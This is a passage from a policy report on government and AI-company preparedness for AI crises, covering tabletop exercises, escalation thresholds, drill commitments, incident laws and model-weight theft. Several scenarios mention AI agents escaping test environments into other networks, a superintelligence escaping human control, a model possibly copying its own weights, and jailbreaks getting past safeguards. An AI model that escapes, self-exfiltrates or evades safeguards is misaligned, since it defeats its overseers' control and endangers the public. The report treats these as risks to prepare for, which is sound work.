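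The most useful evidence would come from a controlled comparison, in which researchers give two similar groups the same task and let only one use the model. If 4 out of 20 novices succeed without the model and 12 out of 20 succeed with it, the uplift is 40 percentage points. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of this kind of uplift, recommends that regulators require developers to report it. Testing novices and experts separately would also help settle the dispute in Viral Uplift, because a gain among novices means that more people could become dangerous, while a gain among experts suggests that the worst possible attack has become worse.

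Such studies take time to organise, and in biology researchers must use harmless tasks in place of the real one, so the meaning of the results is open to dispute. The first message should therefore be sent without waiting for one. It could state what the model did, how often it succeeded, how much help the testers gave it and whether anyone has repeated the result. Government evaluators could then run the test themselves on the developer's servers, so that nobody has to email dangerous material.

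This is easy to rehearse. The facilitator gives a developer's staff one positive result from a biology test and an hour to write the message they would send, addressed to a named recipient. The facilitator then adds two injects: the recipient replies that her agency has no authority over AI models and asks whom else the company has told, and an engineer reports that the second attempt at the test failed.

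## Cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

When a developer warns a government that a model is dangerous, ministers may be unable to check the claim. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced this problem. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over the two turns of RAND's "Day After" format. These sessions are better evidence of how people in government would react than RAND's Robot Insurgency runs, in which most players were analysts.

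### FlowGPT and its open-weight rival

In the first turn, criminals use a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government in the scenario has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The designers drew on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report notes that underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools that make attacks easier for less skilled criminals.

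The cabinet can press FlowGPT's developer to close criminals' accounts, tighten the model's safeguards or hand over records, and it can threaten to stop the funding. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears that is equally capable and has few safeguards. The criminals can move to this model, which no company can shut down. Restricting FlowGPT now hinders them much less, but security firms still lose a tool they use for defence and the developer still loses customers.

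Governments are likely to face the second turn in reality. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a closed model gives criminals a new ability, restricting it might leave several months to repair hospitals' and utilities' systems before open-weight models catch up. A cabinet could treat that point as the deadline for repairs. Ministers who spend those months negotiating with the developer will waste most of the time available.

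*Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports open-weight models where developers and governments can manage the risks, but warns that openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. Governments have to build most of that ability before a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

### When attacks become a national crisis

Criminals attack companies every day, and security agencies handle most of these attacks without involving ministers. Players therefore had to decide when the pace and scale of AI-enabled attacks turned an operational problem into a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that, without clear triggers, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. If serious attacks doubled every week, a cabinet that debated for two weeks would face four times as many by the time it agreed.

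The players wanted governments to agree on escalation thresholds in advance, which is harder than choosing a number. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* describes a test of eight escalation criteria against ten real and constructed incidents. The criteria depended on how an incident was defined, the data that would reveal one and the rule that triggers a response. Gaps in the definitions or the data led to systematic blind spots. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that planners must know who can access what data at each stage of an incident.

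Four invented triggers for the FlowGPT crisis show why the data matters:

| Trigger | Who would know | Would it work for the open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use 100 FlowGPT accounts for attacks in one week | Only the developer | No, because criminals can run the model without an account |
| Investigators link five serious attacks to the same model | Police and the national cyber agency, perhaps weeks later | Sometimes, but no developer can supply the attackers' records |
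| Attacks disrupt ten essential services within 48 hours | Hospitals, utilities and other victims | Yes |
| A test shows that a model can carry out a complete attack alone | The developer, or government testers with access to the model | Yes, and government testers can run the test themselves |

Counting disrupted services doesn't require proof that AI was involved, but it raises the alarm only after the damage. A test result can come before any attack, though it doesn't show that criminals are using the model. A government could reasonably use both, starting preparations after a worrying test result and taking emergency measures once services are disrupted.

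Thresholds can also become a reason for inaction. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point to climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds has blocked joint action. AI developers' published thresholds for dangerous capabilities differ substantially, and there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or below a minimum likelihood, which tends to exclude new dangers from AI.

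Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from the capabilities a government needs in any crisis. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each scenario, they rated government capabilities from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and on harmful side effects. A capability counted as "no-regret" in a scenario if it applied there and scored at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. Its overall score was the share of scenarios in which it was no-regret.

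Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under nearly every decision rule Mengesha and colleagues tried. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis decisively. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model rose to 32%. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. Still, they suggest that a cabinet could convene agencies and call its allies on weak evidence, since this does little harm if the alarm is false, but require much stronger evidence before it restricts a model.

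### Acting against a national champion

The FlowGPT cabinet had another reason to delay. Ministers had promoted the developer as a national champion, so acting against it meant admitting a failure of governance and turning against a strategic asset. The political and economic damage would be immediate, and voters seldom give governments credit for preventing attacks.

One reason to protect the company, besides avoiding embarrassment, is that a country that ruins its only frontier developer may come to depend on foreign models and know even less about them. This argument is stronger in the second turn, when restricting FlowGPT achieves less. In the first turn, participants have to weigh it against attacks that the developer could help stop that day.

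A threshold agreed in advance would let a minister point to a rule instead of a personal decision, but ministers who write a rule can suspend it when it becomes inconvenient. It would be safer for an agency that does not fund the company to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and to publish that judgement afterwards.

Shamir and colleagues' summary combines the results of the three sessions without comparing the countries, though the problem would probably differ between them. France has the closest real equivalent to FlowGPT's developer in Mistral AI, a Paris company whose investors include the state investment bank Bpifrance. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a French cabinet could find that a state-backed French company had released the model that caused the incident. The Dutch interest in Mistral is mainly private, through the chip-equipment maker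 ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in 2025.

### Relying on the developer's account

Players had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they relied on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased assessments and whatever other information it chose to share. They asked for independent technical capacity to evaluate models and for structured flows of information between developers and government. A government needs both, because even skilled testers can't tell from a model how many criminal accounts its developer has closed, and a ministry that receives the developer's records may have nobody who understands them.

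Governments could gain some leverage through grants and contracts, which might require a developer to hand over its test results and report misuse within a day. This suits a company like FlowGPT's developer, which takes public money. It has no effect on a foreign company that sells nothing to the government, so legal duties matter more there, such as the EU's requirement that developers of the most capable models report serious incidents.

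*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes stricter rules. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" containing claims about the model's safety. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then test the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings and obtain documents.

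For FlowGPT, one claim might be that safeguards stop novices from producing working attack software. A single confirmed bypass would weaken that claim and require the company to report, even if nobody yet thought the country was in crisis. The drawback is that people find jailbreaks often, so the agency would need enough staff to pick out the serious ones.

Independent evaluation also depends on access. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, says that France and the EU were founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and that Germany has since established its own institute. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that other countries wanted to learn from this work, and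 that Britain planned to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada.

The EU itself was left out of early access to Mythos. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that companies can cite the risk of EU regulation to justify restricting access, while Washington can cite national security. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm suggests that the new European institutes could negotiate access for their governments. If they fail, they will have mostly older or weaker models to test.

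The open-weight rival is easier to test because government testers can download it and start the same day, without the developer's permission. The second turn therefore takes away the cabinet's leverage over one company but lets any experts the cabinet has examine the rival model freely.

The exercise is weak evidence that governments lack such experts, because dependence on the developer was part of the scenario. The UK institute, which evaluates models, also helped design the exercise. The dispute over Mythos is better evidence because it involved a real model and real governments.

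### Infrastructure, warnings and allies

Players' proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on important systems. Simulated attacks reveal weaknesses that operators can repair, whichever AI model is involved. However, national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so players could not decide whom to help first. If 40 water companies ask for help and the cyber agency has only six teams, the agency needs to know beforehand which companies could switch their pumps to manual control. The players therefore made systematic reviews of cyber defences one of their priorities.

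They also found that giving the most exposed organisations specific, practical information was more useful than broad warnings or silence. Hospital staff can act on a message that names the remote-access software they should disconnect that evening, while a general announcement may only frighten patients.

When working with allies, players had to choose whether to share threat intelligence only in small, trusted networks or widely, including with potential adversaries. A small network protects sources and makes it less likely that attackers learn what investigators know. But the criminals may live in a country outside the network, where only the local police can arrest them. Hospitals in that country may also run the same vulnerable software, which attackers could use as a route into other countries. One compromise would be to share technical details of the attack widely but keep the sources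 within the small network.

Negotiations during the crisis were too slow, so the players wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, recommends diplomatic back-channels and expert networks for AI crises. It also suggests "off-the-shelf" treaties and agreements, which officials draft in advance and keep until an emergency creates the political will to use them. Governments would still have to agree that the emergency had arrived. That may be difficult in Europe, where RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* found that governments' awareness of frontier AI was uneven.

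Players also saw the crisis as a chance to fund lasting improvements while it had ministers' attention. Shamir and colleagues list this among the main issues. The British record after Exercise Cygnus suggests that an exercise alone does not hold ministers' attention for long. A real crisis might, but officials would need to have the budget and legislation ready before ministers lost interest.

### The Canadian workshop on AI in 2030

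Canadian officials had discussed some of the same problems at a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how participants considered possible worlds in 2030 and suggested policies for each. Although it used scenarios, the event was a workshop in FEMA's sense, since nobody played a minister or received injects.

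The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow (five possibilities), whether people can control the systems (two), and how many developers lead the field (three). From the 30 possible combinations they chose five, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect those. In the mildest scenario, AI progress stalls but more people, including criminals, use the technology. In the worst, a superintelligent system, far more capable than people, escapes human control.

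The group considering that system discussed worldwide electromagnetic pulse attacks, as RAND's American players had, and acknowledged that these could cause mass starvation. The participants who imagined a slower future worried about problems closer to the FlowGPT scenario, such as open-source models in criminal hands and infrastructure that depends on a single AI system. They recommended that security services and companies share more information.

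In the closing session, several participants called for early warning systems. One asked what "objective measures and milestones" governments should watch, and suggested specific responses for when AI crossed certain thresholds. Participants also widely supported incident reporting with protection for whistleblowers. A year later, the FlowGPT players acted as a cabinet that had no such thresholds. Neither event produced a threshold that a government could adopt as it stands.

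The European scenario assumed that the cabinet could press a domestic developer for information. Canada, like other countries without a leading developer, depends on foreign companies and their governments. When the Ottawa participants discussed a superintelligence under Chinese control, some were reassured that the United States, an ally, might develop one first. Asked what would happen if that alliance weakened, some thought the pragmatic course was to hope to stay on good terms with Washington. Relying on that hope is a weak plan, so smaller countries have a reason to negotiate access and crisis contacts while relations are good.

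Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide the proposed policies into "no regrets" measures, which are useful in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They recommend starting both as soon as possible, because a dangerous capability may appear too suddenly for governments to catch up. The argument is reasonable for cheap measures such as drafting emergency protocols. It doesn't address how to choose among the expensive ones, and a government cannot pay for everything on a list that runs from job retraining to stockpiles for surviving an internet shutdown.

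### Powers the British government lacks

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, found similar weaknesses in Britain by examining the government's preparedness instead of running an exercise. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the centre's September 2025 report, which concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The report called the existing safeguards, which rely heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile".

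The centre recommended that a planned AI bill allow the government to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. China already includes AI security incidents in its national emergency planning, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.

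The finding is about Britain and does not show whether Germany, France or the Netherlands lack the same powers. But the proposed powers match what the FlowGPT cabinets needed in the first turn, when one company held both the information and the means to restrict the model. They would be less useful in the second turn, because a minister could order British websites to stop hosting the open-weight model, but criminals could keep their copies or download new ones from foreign sites. The government would then depend on hospitals and utilities having made repairs before the model came out and reporting attacks quickly.

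## Drills inside AI companies, and whether any rule requires them

As long as governments lack emergency powers of their own, the response to an AI incident will depend largely on what the developer has prepared. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly promised to rehearse for such incidents, but each later removed the promise from the policy that contained it. OpenAI says it still holds exercises.

### OpenAI's yearly drills

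OpenAI promised to hold safety drills in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy on models that could cause catastrophic harm. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-company committee that advises leadership on dangerous capabilities, "will call for safety drills at a recommended minimum yearly basis" (OpenAI, 2023). The Preparedness team, which also tested models for those capabilities, was to manage the drills.

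OpenAI wanted drills to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. Staff would practise default responses to foreseeable scenarios and find out whether those responses could withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". Few companies admit in writing that their commercial interests might spoil an emergency response. Suppose OpenAI has announced a launch for Thursday, and on Tuesday a tester finds a jailbreak that gives novices usable instructions for a nerve agent. A drill would test whether staff who agree in principle that safety comes first would act on that principle. The head of sales would have to say how much a delay would cost, and somebody else would have to order the delay despite that cost.

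OpenAI's promise did not guarantee a drill every year, because the yearly minimum was only a recommendation. Drills also went through the company's normal decision process, in which the group's chair recommends, the leadership decides and the board can overrule. Executives could therefore decline to hold a drill that would test their own behaviour. OpenAI planned to keep records for its board and staff, but it did not promise to publish the results or announce that a drill had taken place.

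The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions drills only in a change log in the first appendix. One entry reads "Deprioritize safety drills", and OpenAI's stated reason is a shift to a "more durable approach" of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Neither the main text nor the appendices on decision-making and safeguards contain a commitment to hold drills. OpenAI kept its emergency "fast track", which lets the Safety Advisory Group process an urgent report while the group's chair arranges an immediate response with the company's leadership.

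### Whether red-teaming can replace a drill

OpenAI's reason is somewhat persuasive. It was releasing models more often and wanted testing methods that could keep up, and staff in a yearly drill may practise responding to a model that customers no longer use. Red-teamers can also find a flaw before an attacker does, which is better than responding well afterwards. The ways OpenAI listed to assess its safeguards include the time it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak and the past performance of its human monitors. These records come from real events, so they are better evidence of speed than anything people say in a tabletop exercise.

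Red-teamers attack a model or a network, but they do not make an executive decide whether to go ahead with a product launch after a warning that may be false.

| Question | Best way to find out |
|---|---|
| Can a user get past the model's safeguards? | Red-teaming |
| How quickly do engineers patch a known jailbreak? | Records of past jailbreaks |
| Does the engineer on call know who may restrict the model? | A tabletop exercise, or an unannounced telephone call |
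| Can staff switch off one feature without breaking customers' systems? | A live drill |
| Will executives delay a launch that rivals would exploit? | A tabletop exercise, though players risk no real money |

The difference matters most for the costliest decision in OpenAI's framework. If a model reaches what OpenAI calls a "Critical" capability, the company has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One such capability is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Suppose an automated test suggests overnight, partway through a training run, that the unfinished model can do this. The leadership has to decide whether one test is enough to idle thousands of expensive chips, and someone has to know how to stop the run and who is allowed to access the unfinished weights. Attacking a finished product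 would not prepare them to do any of this.

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. In an exercise, a facilitator could announce a rival's launch and its first million customers, then check how many of these conditions the players remember. This would be close to the test of business pressure that OpenAI described in 2023.

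### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI has since written a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, the company says it maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it summarises but does not reproduce.

OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, judge how severe it is and notify the right teams. Response teams then contain it and investigate its cause, scope and effects. Afterwards the company works on longer-term fixes. It also determines whether the law requires it to report the incident and whether to contact anyone else.

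The plan's definitions are designed for operational decisions and cover more than legally reportable incidents. This is sensible because California's definition of a critical safety incident takes effect so late.

OpenAI does not mention drills, tabletop exercises or any other rehearsal of the plan in this document, though the internal plan may well include them. In the public summary, OpenAI also does not commit to reviewing real incidents, and says only that it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". FEMA, by contrast, expects an after-action report even on an exercise. A company that reviews only the incidents it thinks deserve it may overlook near misses that ended well by luck.

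OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year, taking into account changes in the law, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. That review could improve the document, but lawyers could complete it without checking whether the on-call engineer can find the plan.

An exercise would be especially useful for testing how the plan fits with OpenAI's separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, because some incidents belong under both. If an AI agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's network, that is both a model failure and a computer intrusion. Two teams could give contradictory orders, or each could wait for the other. A facilitator could describe such an incident without labelling it and note which plan people open.

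### Anthropic's promise to run exercises

Anthropic made a similar promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. A summary in the March 2025 version commits the company to developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios. The May 2025 version names a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, and severe jailbreaks as scenarios, and adds: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." The company's change log records no change to this item in either 2025 update, so the promise probably dates from the October 2024 version.

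Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about what it would rehearse, but it did not say how often, who would take part or what it would do with the results. Its list included a pause in training, which companies have a strong commercial reason not to practise, but left out a model that acts against its developer. In the same policy, Anthropic said it would prepare staff for possible pauses and, in extreme cases, withdraw a model or delete its weights.

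Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. That version has seven governance commitments, on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside review, and none concerns readiness for incidents. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, doesn't include the exercises either.

Anthropic did not publicly explain this particular change. When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the rewrite: it was often unclear whether a model had passed a capability threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a single company could not meet the most demanding safeguards alone. Its running list of updates, last revised in May 2026, does not mention the exercises either (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, recorded its change and gave a reason that readers could dispute.

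The omission does not show that Anthropic stopped rehearsing. The company says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and deal with legal duties elsewhere. In December 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the framework describes how the company would respond to a safety incident. The framework or an internal plan could include exercises.

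Still, if the promise had stayed in the policy, an outside reviewer could have asked for the date of the last exercise. Under version 3, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Anthropic could instead describe its exercises in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. When a Risk Report describes a precaution already in place, the company must either keep to it or report a noteworthy change, so it could not drop the exercises silently.

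The rewrite also made it harder to decide whether to pause, which is a reason to practise that decision more. The old policy tied a pause to the company's own models and safeguards, while version 3.4 makes some delays depend on competitors. For instance, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. In an exercise, an analyst might report that the nearest rival is a year behind, and a day later in the scenario a newspaper might report that the rival has finished training a similar model. The players would have to decide whether the newspaper story is enough to end the delay.

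### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

The other large developers have made less information public about rehearsals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, recorded "No information found" about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. It did note that, under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities where this would help if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. To do this well, staff would need to know which authority to call, and a short exercise would show whether they do.

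Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework relied on threat modelling, in which experts map how someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe. Threat modelling helps a company decide which capabilities to test for and could supply a good scenario for a drill, but it does not determine who will act when a test finds a dangerous capability.

Microsoft has taken part in both CISA's and the Army's exercises, and Google in the Army's. Neither exercise would reveal problems inside a company, such as the only person who can withdraw a model being unreachable on a long flight.

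Developers could also rehearse together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that these companies belong to and use to share information about threats. A good scenario would be a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The company that finds it has to warn its competitors quickly, knowing that its own model is vulnerable and that a leak would embarrass them all. A joint exercise could establish who at each company would receive such a warning on a weekend.

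### Rehearsing the day after

In October 2026, Axios reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for the public's anger after a catastrophe. According to the article, they expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off access to financial services, the internet or even power and water. It might begin when a swarm of agents escapes from a company's test environment or a criminal finds an unexpected use for a public model. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

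The planners concentrate on political fallout. Before the November elections, they assumed that Democrats would gain ground and move quickly to shut down AI. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because many members of Congress know little about the technology, the economy depends heavily on AI investment, and anyone can already download open-weight models. Curi writes that the planning includes red-teaming of worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". Executives see no chance of regulation passing now and want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

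OpenAI told Axios that it "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". It added that the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

There are good reasons to rehearse the aftermath. In Exercise Cygnus, British officials had no strategy for communicating with the public about rationing treatment, and players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted messages prepared in advance. After a real attack, members of Congress would have to vote on shutdowns and new powers within days. They would vote more sensibly if someone had already explained what a shutdown can and cannot achieve.

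However, the companies are poor teachers on this subject because they would be defending themselves. A company's briefing on the economic cost of slowing AI is useful to a legislator, but it also serves the company. A well-rehearsed political response also would not restore a water supply. Companies need a separate exercise for that, one that includes engineers and has objectives such as cutting off the attackers' accounts within an hour.

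It is unclear how many companies hold such exercises. OpenAI's statement is broad enough to include them, but it omits how often the company's teams meet, whether executives take part and what has changed as a result. The prediction of a major event is only the opinion of people in the industry, but if they are right about the timing, a company that drills once a year will get at most one more exercise before it happens.

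### Plans, reports and audits in law

The main duties under the new AI laws concern documents and reports. Anthropic's summary of SB 53 lists public reports on catastrophic risk, reports of critical safety incidents to the state, confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally, and protection for whistleblowers. Developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The summary does not list a duty to practise that response.

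SB 53 can still make a voluntary promise more binding, because developers face financial penalties if they break the commitments in their published frameworks. A company that put a yearly exercise in its framework would have to hold one. But the penalties also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep the exercise out of the framework and have the company hold it informally. The law would work better here if it required every developer to include an exercise, since no company could then reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

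In Europe, developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a non-binding template for companies to adapt, draws mainly on the code. Its section headed "Serious incident response readiness" would be a natural place for a schedule of exercises.

OpenAI wrote its compliance document to satisfy both California's and the EU's rules, and included a response plan but no exercises. This suggests its lawyers did not think either set of rules required a public commitment to rehearse the plan. A regulator could disagree, and might ask a company how it knows that its plan works.

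Anthropic groups New York's RAISE Act with the Californian and European rules as a measure that leads developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can confirm that a written plan exists by reading it, but would need records of an exercise to see whether staff followed it.

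The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but its details are still open. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include a yearly exercise, which would cost companies of this size little.

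China's Cybersecurity Law explicitly requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as important networks in energy, finance and telecommunications, to prepare emergency plans for cyber incidents and practise them regularly. This requirement was not written for AI, and it covers an AI developer only if the authorities treat its systems as such infrastructure. The Chinese standards committee's guide to emergency response for generative AI services is advisory.

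American nuclear regulation imposes a stricter duty. The operator of a nuclear power plant must exercise its on-site emergency plan every two years, and updating a document does not satisfy this rule. FEMA evaluates how state and local authorities perform in the exercises that involve them.

A similar rule for AI developers could easily produce drills that test very little. A company might choose a mild scenario, send junior staff and record a success. In Britain, some organisations have also held exercises for years without fixing the faults they found. A useful rule would therefore have someone outside the company choose or approve the scenario, require the person who can withdraw a model to take part, and make the company report which faults it has corrected. It should also allow both discussions and live drills.

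### Whether companies should publish the results

Companies have serious reasons to keep exercise findings private. A full report on a simulated theft of model weights might reveal which logs nobody watches at night, how long the security team takes to notice a large transfer, and whose approval unlocks the files. These details would be more useful to a thief than to a competitor. If the exercise concerned a biological capability, the scenario itself might contain dangerous information.

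The legal risk from a drill report is more awkward. Suppose a drill in March shows that a company needs nine hours to restrict a model, and in June criminals use that model to attack a hospital while staff search for the right executive. The March report would help the hospital's lawyers show that the company knew about the fault. Companies sometimes ask outside lawyers to direct cyber exercises, partly hoping to keep the findings confidential in court. Players could also be less candid if they expect the findings to be published.

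Secrecy has drawbacks too. British councils, for example, learned of Exercise Alice too late to use its lessons. AI companies rely on similar cloud services and face similar attackers, so a fault at one of them probably exists at others. When drills are secret, outsiders also cannot tell a company that rehearses seriously from one that has stopped. Neither version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reports whether the drills proposed in 2023 ever took place.

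The companies already have rules for publishing sensitive material in part. OpenAI may redact or summarise the results it publishes under the framework, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports for similar reasons, as well as for legal obligations and personal privacy. Since July 2026 it has required itself to disclose that each redaction exists. In some cases it must also give outside reviewers a nearly unredacted report, and they publish their opinion of both the analysis and the redactions. These rules do not cover exercises, but a company could handle exercises the same way.

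Most of what outsiders need to know about a drill would not help an attacker much. A company could publish a statement like this invented one: "In March we rehearsed the theft of model weights. Eighteen people took part, including the executive who can shut down the service. We met three of our five objectives. We identified nine faults and have corrected six." It could wait to describe the faults until it had fixed them, and give the full report to an auditor or a government agency.

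The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar with exercises in which a mock attack force tries to break into a power plant. It keeps the details of each plant's weaknesses secret and sends Congress a classified report and a public one every year, so legislators can see whether plants are failing without saboteurs learning how to get in.

The lawsuit problem would remain, because even in a short statement the company would be admitting that it missed two objectives. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by limiting the use of exercise reports in court if the company corrects the faults by a deadline. A company that left the nine-hour delay in place until June would lose that protection.

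## A model weight theft exercise, worked through

No organisation appears to have published the results of an exercise centred on the theft of model weights. AI companies may have held some privately, since Anthropic once listed a security incident involving weights among the scenarios it would prepare for. Other companies cannot learn from a private exercise, so a developer that wants to rehearse its response to a theft has to write most of the scenario itself.

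### What organisers have published

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the nearest public example, a simulation that the think tank held in Washington on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium. The simulation began with ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI company might have lost control of a system. Players then faced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. They represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, and had to check the intelligence, consider ways to contain the danger and decide what response would be proportionate.

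One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. The institute concluded that current ways of responding to crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. However, it did not publish the players' decisions, and its account doesn't mention anyone playing the AI company, so readers can learn little from the exercise about what a developer's own staff would do.

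Its ambiguous opening is still worth copying, because security staff who see weights leaving the company's servers may not know whether a person is stealing the model or the model is copying itself.

Other published exercises concern different crises. The cabinet exercises Shamir and colleagues describe were about criminal misuse, and RAND's published "Day After" reports cover attacks, a virus and rival AI programmes. One of the other scenarios in Girven's count may involve a theft.

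Nexus SecOps' *SC-112*, an anonymous, generic training template, gives six to eight players three or four hours to deal with a senior engineer who steals their company's AI model. The players come from security, data science, legal and human resources. In the scenario, the theft causes a $45 million loss and ruins the company's competitive advantage, which is realistic for an ordinary technology company. A frontier developer would also need its chief executive, policy staff and press officers to take part, because outsiders might use the stolen model to attack hospitals.

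In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues called for exercises on model theft, among other incidents, to find gaps in playbooks and clarify who has the authority to act. They argue that existing incident response frameworks largely don't cover model theft. The leaders they consulted in industry, government and civil society ranked better response playbooks third in cost-effectiveness among all their priorities.

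Gekker and colleagues expect that AI companies could protect themselves against highly sophisticated attackers within two to three years, but that protection against a hostile state with a budget in the billions would take at least five years and need the government's help. Until then, a developer has to assume that a determined state might steal its model weights, which is another reason to rehearse.

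### Why a theft is hard to manage

A developer cannot reverse the theft of its model weights. After a jailbreak, it can restrict its model and later restore the service, but none of the deployment corrections described earlier affects a stolen copy. Even if police arrest the thief and seize a computer, they can't prove that no other copy exists. The developer's main task is then to limit what people can do with the stolen weights by warning potential targets and helping them prepare.

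The developer also becomes certain of the theft late, if at all. Banerjee points out in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* that if a state published a stolen model or sold access to it, the developer could easily recognise it. AI companies would then tighten their security, so the thief might not get a second chance. A thief that wants to steal again therefore has a reason to use the model quietly. The developer may then have to make its most important decisions with only an unexplained transfer to go on.

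Finally, disclosure may alert the thief, who could then destroy evidence, leave the country or pass the weights on before the police arrive. This is a good reason to tell few people at first, but a much weaker reason to tell nobody, because the same intruder may be inside another AI company's network, and hospitals cannot prepare for an attack they have not heard about. The developer has to decide who can act on the information now and whether they can keep it secret.

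### When the reporting clocks start

Three sets of rules might require a developer to report a theft. Only the European one clearly applies to the theft itself.

| Rule | Does a theft count if nobody is hurt? | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
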